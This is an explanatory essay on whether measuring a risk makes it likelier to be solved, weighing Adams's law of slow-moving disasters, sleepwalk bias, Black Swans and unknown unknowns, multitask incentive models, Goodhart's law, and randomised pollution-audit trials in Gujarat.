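# Does measuring a risk make it more likely to be solved? Known problems and unknown unknowns

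## The two claims and what each would have to show

Some dangers have almost vanished from modern life, while others have kept killing people for decades after everybody knew about them. Economists, accident investigators, forecasters and philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and two claims recur in their arguments. The first, which we can call the measurement claim, is that people fix the dangers they can see, measure and reward each other for reducing. The second, the surprise claim, is that the worst harm comes from dangers that nobody had listed and that nobody was therefore measuring.

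Arguments about the two claims tend not to distinguish between whether anyone had conceived of a danger, whether anyone had measured it, and whether anyone gained by reducing it. In the case of tobacco, doctors identified the danger and statisticians counted the deaths, but the companies best placed to reduce the harm made their money by selling more cigarettes.

### Adams's law and sleepwalk bias

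Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, made the boldest version of the measurement claim. He stated his Law of Slow-Moving Disasters in an interview printed in *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*: "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He concluded that the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, would probably turn out all right.

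A commenter on Stefan Schubert's essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) listed Adams's own examples. Thomas Malthus warned that population would outrun food, but farmers raised their yields. Adams grew up expecting a global nuclear war that never came. People thought the world would have run out of oil by now, but drillers kept finding new ways to extract it. People also expected government debt to ruin the United States, but then the deficit shrank.

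Other commenters pointed out problems with all four examples. Malthus made his forecast conditional on unlimited population growth, which he did not think inevitable. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which almost no one expected, so it is an odd example of a disaster that people foresaw and avoided. The deficit shrank, but the debt kept growing. One commenter also wondered how many items on the list had ever been likely to become disasters. That objection is the most serious, because a catastrophe that was never coming counts as a success for the law, so any collection of false alarms would confirm it.

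Readers of the book review offered counterexamples, among them tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade. A defender of the law replied that nobody could judge these cases without settling what "fixed" means, how long is too long, and who was supposed to act. His opponent thought a full definition unnecessary, because a problem that is still getting worse is not fixed. Smoking deaths were still rising worldwide about six decades after researchers established that smoking kills. The defender pointed to falling death rates in the United States and expected poorer countries to follow.

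The slave trade is evidence against Adams's claim for another reason. Slavers could see the harm from the first voyage, without anyone having to discover or measure it, but they had no reason to stop because it fell on the people they enslaved. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who cause it an externality. Adams mentions only seeing the problem, but a measurement claim worth testing also has to include a reason to act.

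Schubert makes a smaller claim than Adams. He thinks forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avert a bad outcome, and so expect humanity to sleepwalk into disasters that it actually works to avoid. He cites Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent revolution, along with forecasts of resource exhaustion and the Y2K scare over computers that stored years as two digits. He attributes the bias to two causes. Extending a trend line is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters don't clearly separate predicting a disaster from warning of one.

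The slide from warning to flat prediction may even be useful. A warning takes the form "disaster, unless somebody acts". Listeners know that somebody will act, so the warning has little effect on them. A flat prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, alarms them more. They act to prevent the disaster, and the prediction fails because people believed it. Schubert calls such predictions self-defeating. They make the historical record hard to interpret, since a failed prediction of disaster may have been a false alarm or may have led people to prevent the disaster. He adds that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, if people relax on hearing that others will cope.

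*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives a small example from its author's attempts to forecast the course of Covid. The forecasts exaggerated the differences between countries because they left out how people would behave once they feared ending up in hospital.

When a commenter brought up Adams's law, Schubert explained how his own view differs. Adams makes an all-things-considered claim about what will happen, while sleepwalk bias is a *pro tanto* consideration, one that other considerations may outweigh. A single clear counterexample would refute Adams's law but not sleepwalk bias. So when a commenter offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008, Schubert could answer that he had never denied that people sleepwalk, only that they do it as often as forecasters expect. As another commenter observed, testing that would take a representative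 sample of old warnings and a record of how each turned out. Neither side in the thread had such a sample, and both relied on hand-picked cases.

Schubert did say when he would expect sleepwalking after all:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- the people who matter cannot easily observe it, or cannot tell whether it will happen;
- they can observe it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out;
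- conflict or free-riding stops them from acting together;
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than they thought.

The first three conditions concern noticing the danger in time, and the last two concern the ability to act. Reversing the list gives a claim about measurement that includes its exceptions, and this claim is much more plausible than Adams's law.

Adams counts slowness as an advantage because it gives people time. A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, treats it as a problem. According to the report, slow threats seldom move people to act even when they get attention, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large, gradual threats. Both views can be right if they apply to different dangers.

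Schubert has since found an element of sleepwalk bias in the debate over AI risk. Matthew Barnett similarly argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that society would give AI risk something close to the diligence it deserves, and cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign of this. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a response can stop after it has begun.

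### Dangers that nobody had listed

The best-known statement of the surprise claim comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) defines a Black Swan as an event with three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to the Old World's certainty, before Europeans reached Australia, that all swans were white. Taleb holds that a small number of such events explain almost everything in the world, including the war of 1914, the rise of Hitler, the end of the Soviet bloc and the market crash of 1987. He supports this with examples and an exercise in which readers count the important events of their own lives and ask how many happened on schedule, but not with a systematic count.

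Taleb's next argument is surprisingly close to Adams's. He writes that if the attacks of September 11, 2001 had been reasonably conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would have failed. If anyone had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer people would have lived on the exposed coasts and a warning system would have been in place. In his words, "What you know cannot really hurt you." Taleb therefore bases the surprise claim on the measurement claim. People defend themselves against what they expect, so the harm that gets through is harm they didn't expect. The smokers and the enslaved are counterexamples to this step in his argument, as they are to Adams's law.

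The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this worry to technology in his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, and *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) reproduces his definition. Under this hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, as Bostrom defines it, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone abhors, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

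Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, but nobody in 1930 could have known that a nuclear weapon would have to be expensive. Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nuclear weapons are hard to build because fissile material is hard to obtain, which is a lucky fact about physics and chemistry. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one experiment could burn the surface of the planet.

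Nobody has shown that the Earth holds anything comparable. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis also differs from the surprise claim. If easy nukes existed, everyone would know about them within days of the first explosion and could measure the damage exactly. The danger would persist because nobody could police it, so the scenario challenges the step in the measurement claim from measuring a risk to acting on it.

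Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, emphasises dangers that have yet to be discovered. He describes destructive capabilities as "latent in nature", where people may find them by accident. The inventors of asbestos products, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs all meant to help, and the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test badly misjudged their device. His chief concern is artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, because it could uncover unsuspected dangers ten or a hundred times faster while defences still developed only as fast as institutions could act. Without superintelligence, he has "considerable faith in human ingenuity". He also writes that "seeing problems is often at the root of solving them", and elsewhere he calls the feedback by which visible harm leads people to make a technology safer the safety loop. Nielsen therefore accepts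 much of both claims.

### Terms, and the evidence each claim needs

A known problem here is a danger that somebody has identified and described, whether or not anyone has measured it or acted on it. Its measurability is how cheaply, reliably and credibly people can observe its size or their progress against it. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes reducing the danger worthwhile for people who can reduce it. A problem counts as solved when the harm has fallen to a small fraction of its peak, or of what people credibly expected, and somebody is keeping it there. Smoking in the United States remains unsolved by that standard, since the discussion of Adams's book included an estimate of 400,000 deaths a year.

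An unknown unknown is a danger that the people exposed to it have not conceived of, so it appears on no list except, at most, under the catch-all, the "something else" entry for everything not named. American weapons builders were using the phrase by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and the industry soon shortened the second to "unk-unks". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the full phrase famous on February 12, 2002, when a reporter asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was a poor example, because Rumsfeld knew exactly what he did not know. KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* recounts that the reporter replied at once that this sounded like a known unknown, and that Rumsfeld declined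 to say which it was.

The measurement claim is that people are more likely to solve a measured risk than an unmeasured one that is otherwise identical. Comparing measured and unmeasured risks cannot establish this, because people often start measuring a problem once they have decided to fix it. Better evidence comes from randomised trials and from natural experiments, which use a change researchers did not control, such as a new monitoring schedule, to isolate the effect of measurement. The evidence must also show that the harm itself fell, not just the measured number, because under Goodhart's law a measure that people turn into a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

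The surprise claim is about what fraction of all the harm over some period came from dangers that nobody exposed to them had conceived of. Testing it requires dated evidence of which dangers people had thought of beforehand. It also requires weighting harms by size, because many are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total. Historical counts cannot include the most extreme case, existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

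### How both claims can be true

How likely dangers are to be solved and what share of total harm they cause can vary independently. As a hypothetical example, suppose a society faces 100 dangers. Each does 10 units of harm if unsolved and 1 unit if solved, except for one that nobody has conceived of, which does 1,000.

| Dangers | Number | Solved | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and measured | 60 | 48 | 168 |
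| Known but unmeasured | 30 | 6 | 246 |
| Unconceived | 10 | 0 | 1,090 |

People solve 80 per cent of the measured dangers and 15 per cent of the unmeasured ones (6 out of 40). If measuring causes this difference, the measurement claim is true here by a wide margin. Unconceived dangers cause 72 per cent of the 1,504 units of total harm, so the surprise claim is also true.

If the society instead solved none of its measured dangers, total harm would rise to 1,936 and the unconceived share would drop to 56 per cent. Solving known problems therefore raises the unconceived share even when no hidden danger has grown, so a rising share could be a sign that measurement works.

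The unconceived share and the priorities both depend heavily on one event. If the giant danger did 10 units of harm like the others, the unconceived share would be 19 per cent and the priorities would change, but the rates of solution would stay the same. As the example stands, measuring the 30 neglected dangers and then solving them at the 80 per cent rate would save 162 units. Finding the giant danger in time, with an 80 per cent chance of cutting its harm by nine tenths, would save 720 on average, but nobody in the example knows where to look for it.

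### Unconceived dangers and neglected warnings

Real cases are harder to sort. Crossing measurement with outcome gives four cells:

| | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Airline crashes: deaths per passenger fell roughly 50-fold in 50 years | Carbon dioxide emissions |
| **Unmeasured** | Taleb's imagined cockpit-door law | The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which struck coasts without a warning system |

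The airline figure is Nielsen's, and he counts carbon dioxide among the harms that markets handle badly because they fall on third parties. The lower left cell holds a thought experiment because real successes of this kind leave almost no trace. In his prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked bulletproof cockpit doors by September 10, 2001. The attacks never happen. The airlines resent the expense, voters may well throw him out, and his obituary doesn't mention the law. Historians undercount such successes, so any comparison drawn from the historical record will be biased in favour of the measurement claim, making unmeasured dangers look harder to solve than they are.

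The lower right cell mixes unknown unknowns with neglected warnings, which somebody identified in advance but those able to act ignored or dismissed. A neglected danger can also be very well measured, as tobacco was. The two kinds of failure need very different remedies. Rewards and penalties can make an official listen to an existing warning, but nobody can offer a reward for reducing a danger that nobody has thought of. Unknown unknowns call for wider searching, or for general robustness against shocks of unknown origin, which Taleb prefers to better prediction.

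After an event, it is hard to tell whether it was a true surprise or a neglected warning. Taleb stresses that a Black Swan depends on the observer. September 11, for example, surprised the victims but not the hijackers, and several American agencies each had pieces of warning. Hindsight makes true surprises look like neglected warnings, while officials who ignored a warning have an incentive to say that nobody could have known.

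The surprise claim depends heavily on how dangers are sorted. Taleb lists the war of 1914 among his surprises, while the commenter on Schubert's essay lists it as a disaster that diplomats watched approach for more than a month. Suppose the 1,000-unit danger in the example were a similar case, and a historian moved it from the unconceived row to the row of known but unmeasured dangers. The unconceived share would fall from 72 per cent to 6, even though the total harm and the rates of solution had not changed.

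## Theory: how measurement leads to solutions, and where it fails

Measurement alone does not reduce harm. People have to notice the harm, trace it to a cause, agree on its size, make reducing it worthwhile, find a remedy and check that the remedy worked. Failure at any of these six steps can leave the harm in place.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much measurement can help. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds four times in five, independently of the others. People would then solve 26 per cent of their problems. Better instruments mostly help people notice a harm, estimate its size and check the remedy. Making those three steps certain would raise the figure to 51 per cent. But if nobody able to reduce the harm gains by doing so, the figure is zero, however good the instruments are. Cigarette companies were in roughly this position.

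### What goes wrong between detection and remedy

Slow growth makes a harm hard to notice. The Wilson Center report cites an estimate by David Rejeski, a researcher there, that changes below roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year escape political notice. College tuition and health care costs, which were growing by more than 6 per cent a year, made headlines, while global deforestation, at about 1 per cent, attracted much less attention. The threshold is one researcher's estimate. Even a harm growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. *Blindsided by Change* (Olson and Rejeski, 2017) counts nearly all of the most serious environmental problems, including climate change and species extinction, as slow threats.

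People also miss harms unlike any they have met before. *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems* (Scheffer, Westley and Brock, 2003) gives the example of endocrine disrupters, various chemicals that interfere with the hormones of animals and humans. The problem existed long before anybody knew to look for it.

Once people have noticed a harm, they have to work out who is causing it. Suppose ten factories share a river, and an inspector can measure only the total pollution. If a clean-up costs one factory $1 and saves each of the ten $0.50, it saves $5 in total, but the factory that pays for it loses money, so no factory does it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a general result of this kind that the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982. When nobody can observe individual effort and a team must divide exactly what it produces, in general no sharing rule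 leads its members to make the efficient amount of effort. A meter on each factory's outflow would help the inspector because it would show how much each one pollutes, which a more precise measurement of the whole river would not.

Holmström also worked out that an extra measurement has value only if it adds information about what the person did beyond what the existing measurements provide. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), he illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed amount for each break-in, whatever the size of the loss, because the size adds no further information about the precautions.

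People may agree on the cause of a harm and still disagree about its size. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are much easier to count than the damage each tonne does. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives rough official estimates of the damage per tonne of $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden. A Pigouvian tax, which charges polluters for the damage they do, would be more than twenty times as high under the Biden estimate as under the Trump estimate.

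The next step is to tie a reward or penalty to the measure, through a tax, a fine, a bonus or a market in permits like the one for factory emissions in the Indian city of Surat. Economic theory explains why this works better when the measure is good. In Holmström's simplest model, an employer pays a worker according to a noisy measure of results, and has to compensate the worker for the risk that the noise adds to their pay. The best share of the gain to pass on to the worker is 1/(1 + *rσ²c*), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ²* is the variance of the noise and *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If *r* and *c* are both 1, the best share is the whole gain when the measure is perfect, half when the variance is 1 and a fifth when it is 4. The worker's effort falls in the same proportion. Better measurement therefore leads to more effort in this model, but the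 result holds for a worker with only one task.

A remedy may not exist, or it may bring a new danger. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which solved that problem but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage. Even a remedy that seems to work needs a check that is hard to game, because a factory that knows when an air monitor is running can clean up only on that day.

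### When markets supply safety

Nielsen's safety loop works fastest when the danger to the buyer is immediate and visible. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Three Comets soon broke up in flight. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer jets.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen originally blamed the Comet's crashes on its square windows, but he added a correction on March 16, 2026. Soren Bjornstad had told him that the windows were not the problem and that the story came from a widely reported misreading of the accident report. De Havilland did strengthen the pressurised cabin, the windows and other openings against metal fatigue, which lowered the accident rate. The loop worked even though the popular explanation was wrong, because passengers only needed to know that Comets crashed,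 while the cause mattered to the people redesigning the aircraft.

Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could. The deputy said rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't fit them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the market's demand for safety is, since so little was left to improve. The answer also shows a limit to that demand, because passengers will not give up much comfort for a benefit they cannot see.

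Nielsen expects markets to supply too little safety when:

- the harm takes a long time to appear, as with asbestos;
- it falls on third parties or on everyone at once, as with exhaust fumes from cars;
- it is hard to see or measure;
- it is spread thinly over many people, or nobody can claim a property right against it;
- it damages norms or values.

The history of refrigerants fits his account well. The ammonia leaks killed people near the refrigerator, and manufacturers responded without a treaty. The ozone damage was slow, hard to see and shared by everyone, and dealing with it took the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Even then, private interest helped. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to become a major seller of them. After some hesitation, it supported the switch.

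Seat belts fit less well. A car crash injures the buyer immediately and visibly, but many car companies opposed seat-belt laws for a long time. This may be because people blamed crashes on drivers rather than cars. If so, the buyer must both suffer visible harm and attribute it to the product.

For harms that markets neglect, Nielsen looks to treaties and laws such as the Clean Air Act. He thinks people generally respond better when they expect a threat to be worse. His evidence is a handful of successes, and he says the response to nuclear weapons and climate change is still insufficient. This pattern also requires people to expect the threat, so it offers no protection against an unknown unknown.

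### How a reward can drain effort from an unmeasured task

Most people who reduce dangers have more than one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can make it counterproductive to reward what an employer can measure. In their opening example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

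A hypothetical safety officer at a chemical plant faces the same choice. The officer divides the day between repairing listed faults, which the plant counts, and searching for unlisted ones, which it cannot count. Let *t* be the hours of repairs, *u* the hours of searching and *b* the bonus for each hour of repairs. The officer likes the work up to a point and then tires of it, so the personal burden of a day is ½*t*² + ½*u*² + ½*tu* − 6(*t* + *u*). Because of the ½*tu* term, more time on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring.

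The officer keeps working on each task until the burden of another hour equals the pay for it. This gives *t* + ½*u* − 6 = *b* and *u* + ½*t* − 6 = 0, so *t* = 4 + 4*b*/3 and *u* = 4 − 2*b*/3. Suppose an hour of repairs prevents 1 unit of harm and an hour of searching prevents 3.

| Bonus per hour of repairs | Hours of repairs | Hours of searching | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
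| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the officer works longer and does three times as many repairs, but the plant is less safe. Its managers would see only the repairs and conclude that the bonus had worked.

Whether the plant should pay a bonus depends on how much the searching is worth. If an hour of searching prevents *v* units of harm, the best bonus is 1 − *v*/2, after weighing the officer's effort against the harm prevented. The best bonus is a half when *v* is 1 and zero when *v* is 2. When *v* is 3 it is negative, so the plant would do better to discourage repairs slightly. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula allows the same result even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

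They also analyse the extreme case in which the worker does not care how the hours are divided among tasks. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time then makes the builder focus entirely on speed, so a fixed wage is best if the neglected qualities are essential.

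The result depends on the two tasks competing. If repairing known faults made searching easier, perhaps because the officer already had the machine open, the ½*tu* term would have a minus sign, and each unit of bonus would add two thirds of an hour of searching. A researcher would therefore need to find out whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people's time before concluding that measuring known dangers weakens the search for unknown ones.

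When the tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with stronger rewards for the first worker. The plant would hire a second officer on a fixed salary whose only job is to search.

The model fits some facts about employment. Studies of electronics firms found that companies tend to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when they have trouble measuring each person's sales. There is less evidence on safety. Holmström suggests that pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results was probably one cause of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because inspectors could not easily check whether crews followed every safety rule. People have explained that accident in many different ways, so it illustrates the model but does not test it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium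 under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same model to the targets that developers use to train AI systems.

### Goodhart's law is a different problem

In the table, every repair was real and the count was accurate, but the count left out the work where the loss occurred. Goodhart's law concerns a problem with the measure itself. If the officer splits one fault into three entries, the count rises but the number of real repairs does not. An audit would catch the false entries, but it would not restore the lost hours of searching.

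In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned, in a remark about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Holmström treats manipulation as a second variant of the multitask model. In this variant, the employer values only one activity, but a second, worthless activity also raises the measured result. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet daily sales goals opened accounts that customers didn't know about. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

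Goodhart's law can also apply when nobody cheats, because selecting very hard on an imperfect measure picks out the cases where the measure is most misleading. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.

The harm from selecting on an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the link between measure and goal weakens only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed, the link can disappear, or reverse so that choosing a higher score gives a worse result. The paper's rule of thumb for thicker-tailed errors is that a correlation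 of 0.9 justifies selecting only about the top half, while selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

When a regulator ranks factories by reported accidents, most reports may be roughly right while a few factories hide nearly all their accidents. Closing the tenth of factories with the most reported accidents would probably still improve safety, but giving a prize to the factory with the fewest could easily reward the one that hides the most.

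Manheim recommends that regulators make measures harder to game by using several together, varying them at random, keeping them secret or choosing them after the event. However, secret measures reduce trust and seem unfair to the people being judged. He also advises that, before introducing a measure, designers imagine how they would cheat it.

### Why societies respond late

Accurate, public measurements can also have no effect for years. Scheffer and colleagues divide the delay before regulation into three phases. In the first, nobody has detected the problem. In the second, experts recognise it, but the public does not yet agree that something must be done. In the third, the public agrees, but the government has not acted.

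Their mathematical model covers the second phase. Each person is either pressing for regulation (active, +1) or not (passive, −1), and *A* is the average attitude. People respond both to how worthwhile acting seems and to social pressure to agree with everyone else. The average settles where *A* = tanh[(*h* + 2*cA*)/*s*]. Here *h* is half the difference between the perceived payoffs of acting and staying passive, *c* is the strength of peer pressure, *s* is the variation between individuals, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

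Because *A* is on both sides of the equation, opinion reinforces itself. When *s* is 1, the problem grows slowly and peer pressure is weak (*c* = 0.1), half the people are active when *h* is zero and about 78 per cent when it reaches 0.53. With strong peer pressure (*c* = 1), a society that starts out passive is still only about 15 per cent active at 0.53, although acting has looked worthwhile on its merits since *h* passed zero. If the problem then grows slightly more, the active share jumps to about 99 per cent. People then stay active until *h* falls to about −0.53, so the switch back is late too.

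Two societies with identical measurements can therefore respond very differently. The model also shows how a study's timing can distort a test of the measurement claim. Researchers would find that measurement had no effect if their study ended before the jump, and would attribute the whole jump to the latest report if it began just before.

Scheffer and colleagues expect longer delays for complicated problems, since people who cannot judge for themselves rely more on those around them. Respected authorities can prolong the delay by playing a problem down, and other problems can draw attention away from it. Activists who raise false alarms are less likely to be believed the next time. Well-connected or charismatic leaders can make the jump happen sooner.

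The model's evidence for peer pressure comes mainly from small-group psychology. In Solomon Asch's experiment, participants matching the lengths of lines made errors less than 1 per cent of the time when alone. When everyone else in the group had secretly agreed to choose the wrong line, participants made the same mistake more than a third of the time. This supports the model's central assumption, but judging lines for an afternoon is very different from decades of environmental politics, and the equation was not fitted to the history of any real regulation.

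In the third phase, the obstacle is politics. A small group that profits from a harmful activity can often organise better than the many people who each suffer a little from it. Each member of the larger group also has a reason to leave the effort to others. Regulation takes longest when power is unequal and no central authority can decide, and Scheffer and colleagues give global warming as an example. Better measurement may settle disputes about the facts, but it does not weaken those who gain from delay.

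### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

A new technology is a harder problem because its harms may not have happened yet. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

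The second half of the dilemma is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that groups form with an interest in keeping it. Good measurements may therefore arrive only when the opposition is strong enough to resist action. Under Adams's law, by contrast, time always helps the people trying to solve the problem.

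*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma. Both halves are matters of degree. Knowledge of a technology's effects may grow faster than dependence on it, leaving a period when people know enough to act and can still change course. They can also lengthen that period. For example, DuPont's early search for substitutes made it cheaper to abandon CFCs once scientists understood the damage. Collingridge himself favoured choices that people can correct later, so that mistakes are easier to discover and undo.

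In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He accepted anticipation for well-understood, predictable dangers. For other dangers he preferred resilience, because most specific predictions will be wrong and the money spent on them won't be available when a different danger arrives.

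A hypothetical town illustrates his argument. It has 100 units of money to spend on protection against 100 possible dangers, and nobody knows which one will strike. If the town divides the money equally, it has 1 unit of protection against the danger that strikes. If it keeps a general reserve of money, skills and equipment instead, it can use the whole reserve against that danger. Even if the reserve is only 30 per cent as effective as a specific defence, the town gets 30 units of protection. The reserve would also work against a danger that was not among the 100.

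Wildavsky also defended trial and error. He argued that people learn what is dangerous by using things, and that a rule forbidding any trial without proof of safety would also prevent them from discovering safer things. The Comet supports his argument, because engineers learned from its failures and later passengers benefited.

But people can learn from an error only if somebody survives it, and a reserve is useful only if there is time to use it. If each new technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the society that tries it, a society that tries 1,000 of them has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving, however quickly it learns from its smaller mistakes.

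Irreversible damage raises the same objection on a smaller scale. Scheffer and colleagues describe shallow lakes that absorb more and more nutrients with little visible change, then suddenly turn murky and recover only with difficulty. By the time anyone detects the problem, it may be too late. Resilience can help if it makes the first error smaller, for instance when people try a technology in one place before using it everywhere. But knowing which errors a small trial would contain takes some anticipation.

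American bomb designers faced both kinds of error. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it could not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. As Nielsen recounts, the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Physicists were able to learn from that mistake, which would have been impossible if they had been wrong about the nitrogen.

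## Randomised trials and laboratory games on measurement and incentives

If the theory is right, measuring a harm should do little unless somebody who can reduce it gains by doing so. Economists working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have run three randomised trials that come close to testing this. In each trial, a lottery decided which factories got the new arrangement, so the factories with and without it differed at the start only by chance. The trials are easy to compare because largely the same team ran all three and most of the factories were textile plants, many in Surat.

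### When the polluter pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution risks losing the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently did not take all the required samples.

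To find out what the plants were really emitting, the researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors working under the ordinary rules reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. They put 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit.

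The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. They also had the colleges recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year they paid more to the auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks.

About 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit under the ordinary rules, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in more honest firms.

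About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated difference also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

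Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose only from 57 to 60 per cent. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit. Closure warnings and power cuts made up less than a tenth of the regulator's responses to plants up to 50 per cent over the limit, but more than 70 per cent of its responses to plants at over ten times the limit.

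The trial changed how auditors were paid but left the penalties for polluting unchanged. For the plants, the main difference was that the regulator was now likely to see their true readings. Better measurement did reduce harm, but mostly at plants that already faced a serious penalty if the regulator had accurate information.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so how much each part contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

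### What monitors did on their own

A continuous emissions monitor in a factory chimney records particulates minute by minute and can send the readings straight to the regulator. It can replace an auditor, but someone still has to calibrate it, and the auditor's conflict of interest passes to that person if the plant pays them. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, report that when plants paid for their own calibration, the monitors gave suspiciously low readings. Independent recalibration in 2017 put the true emissions much higher.

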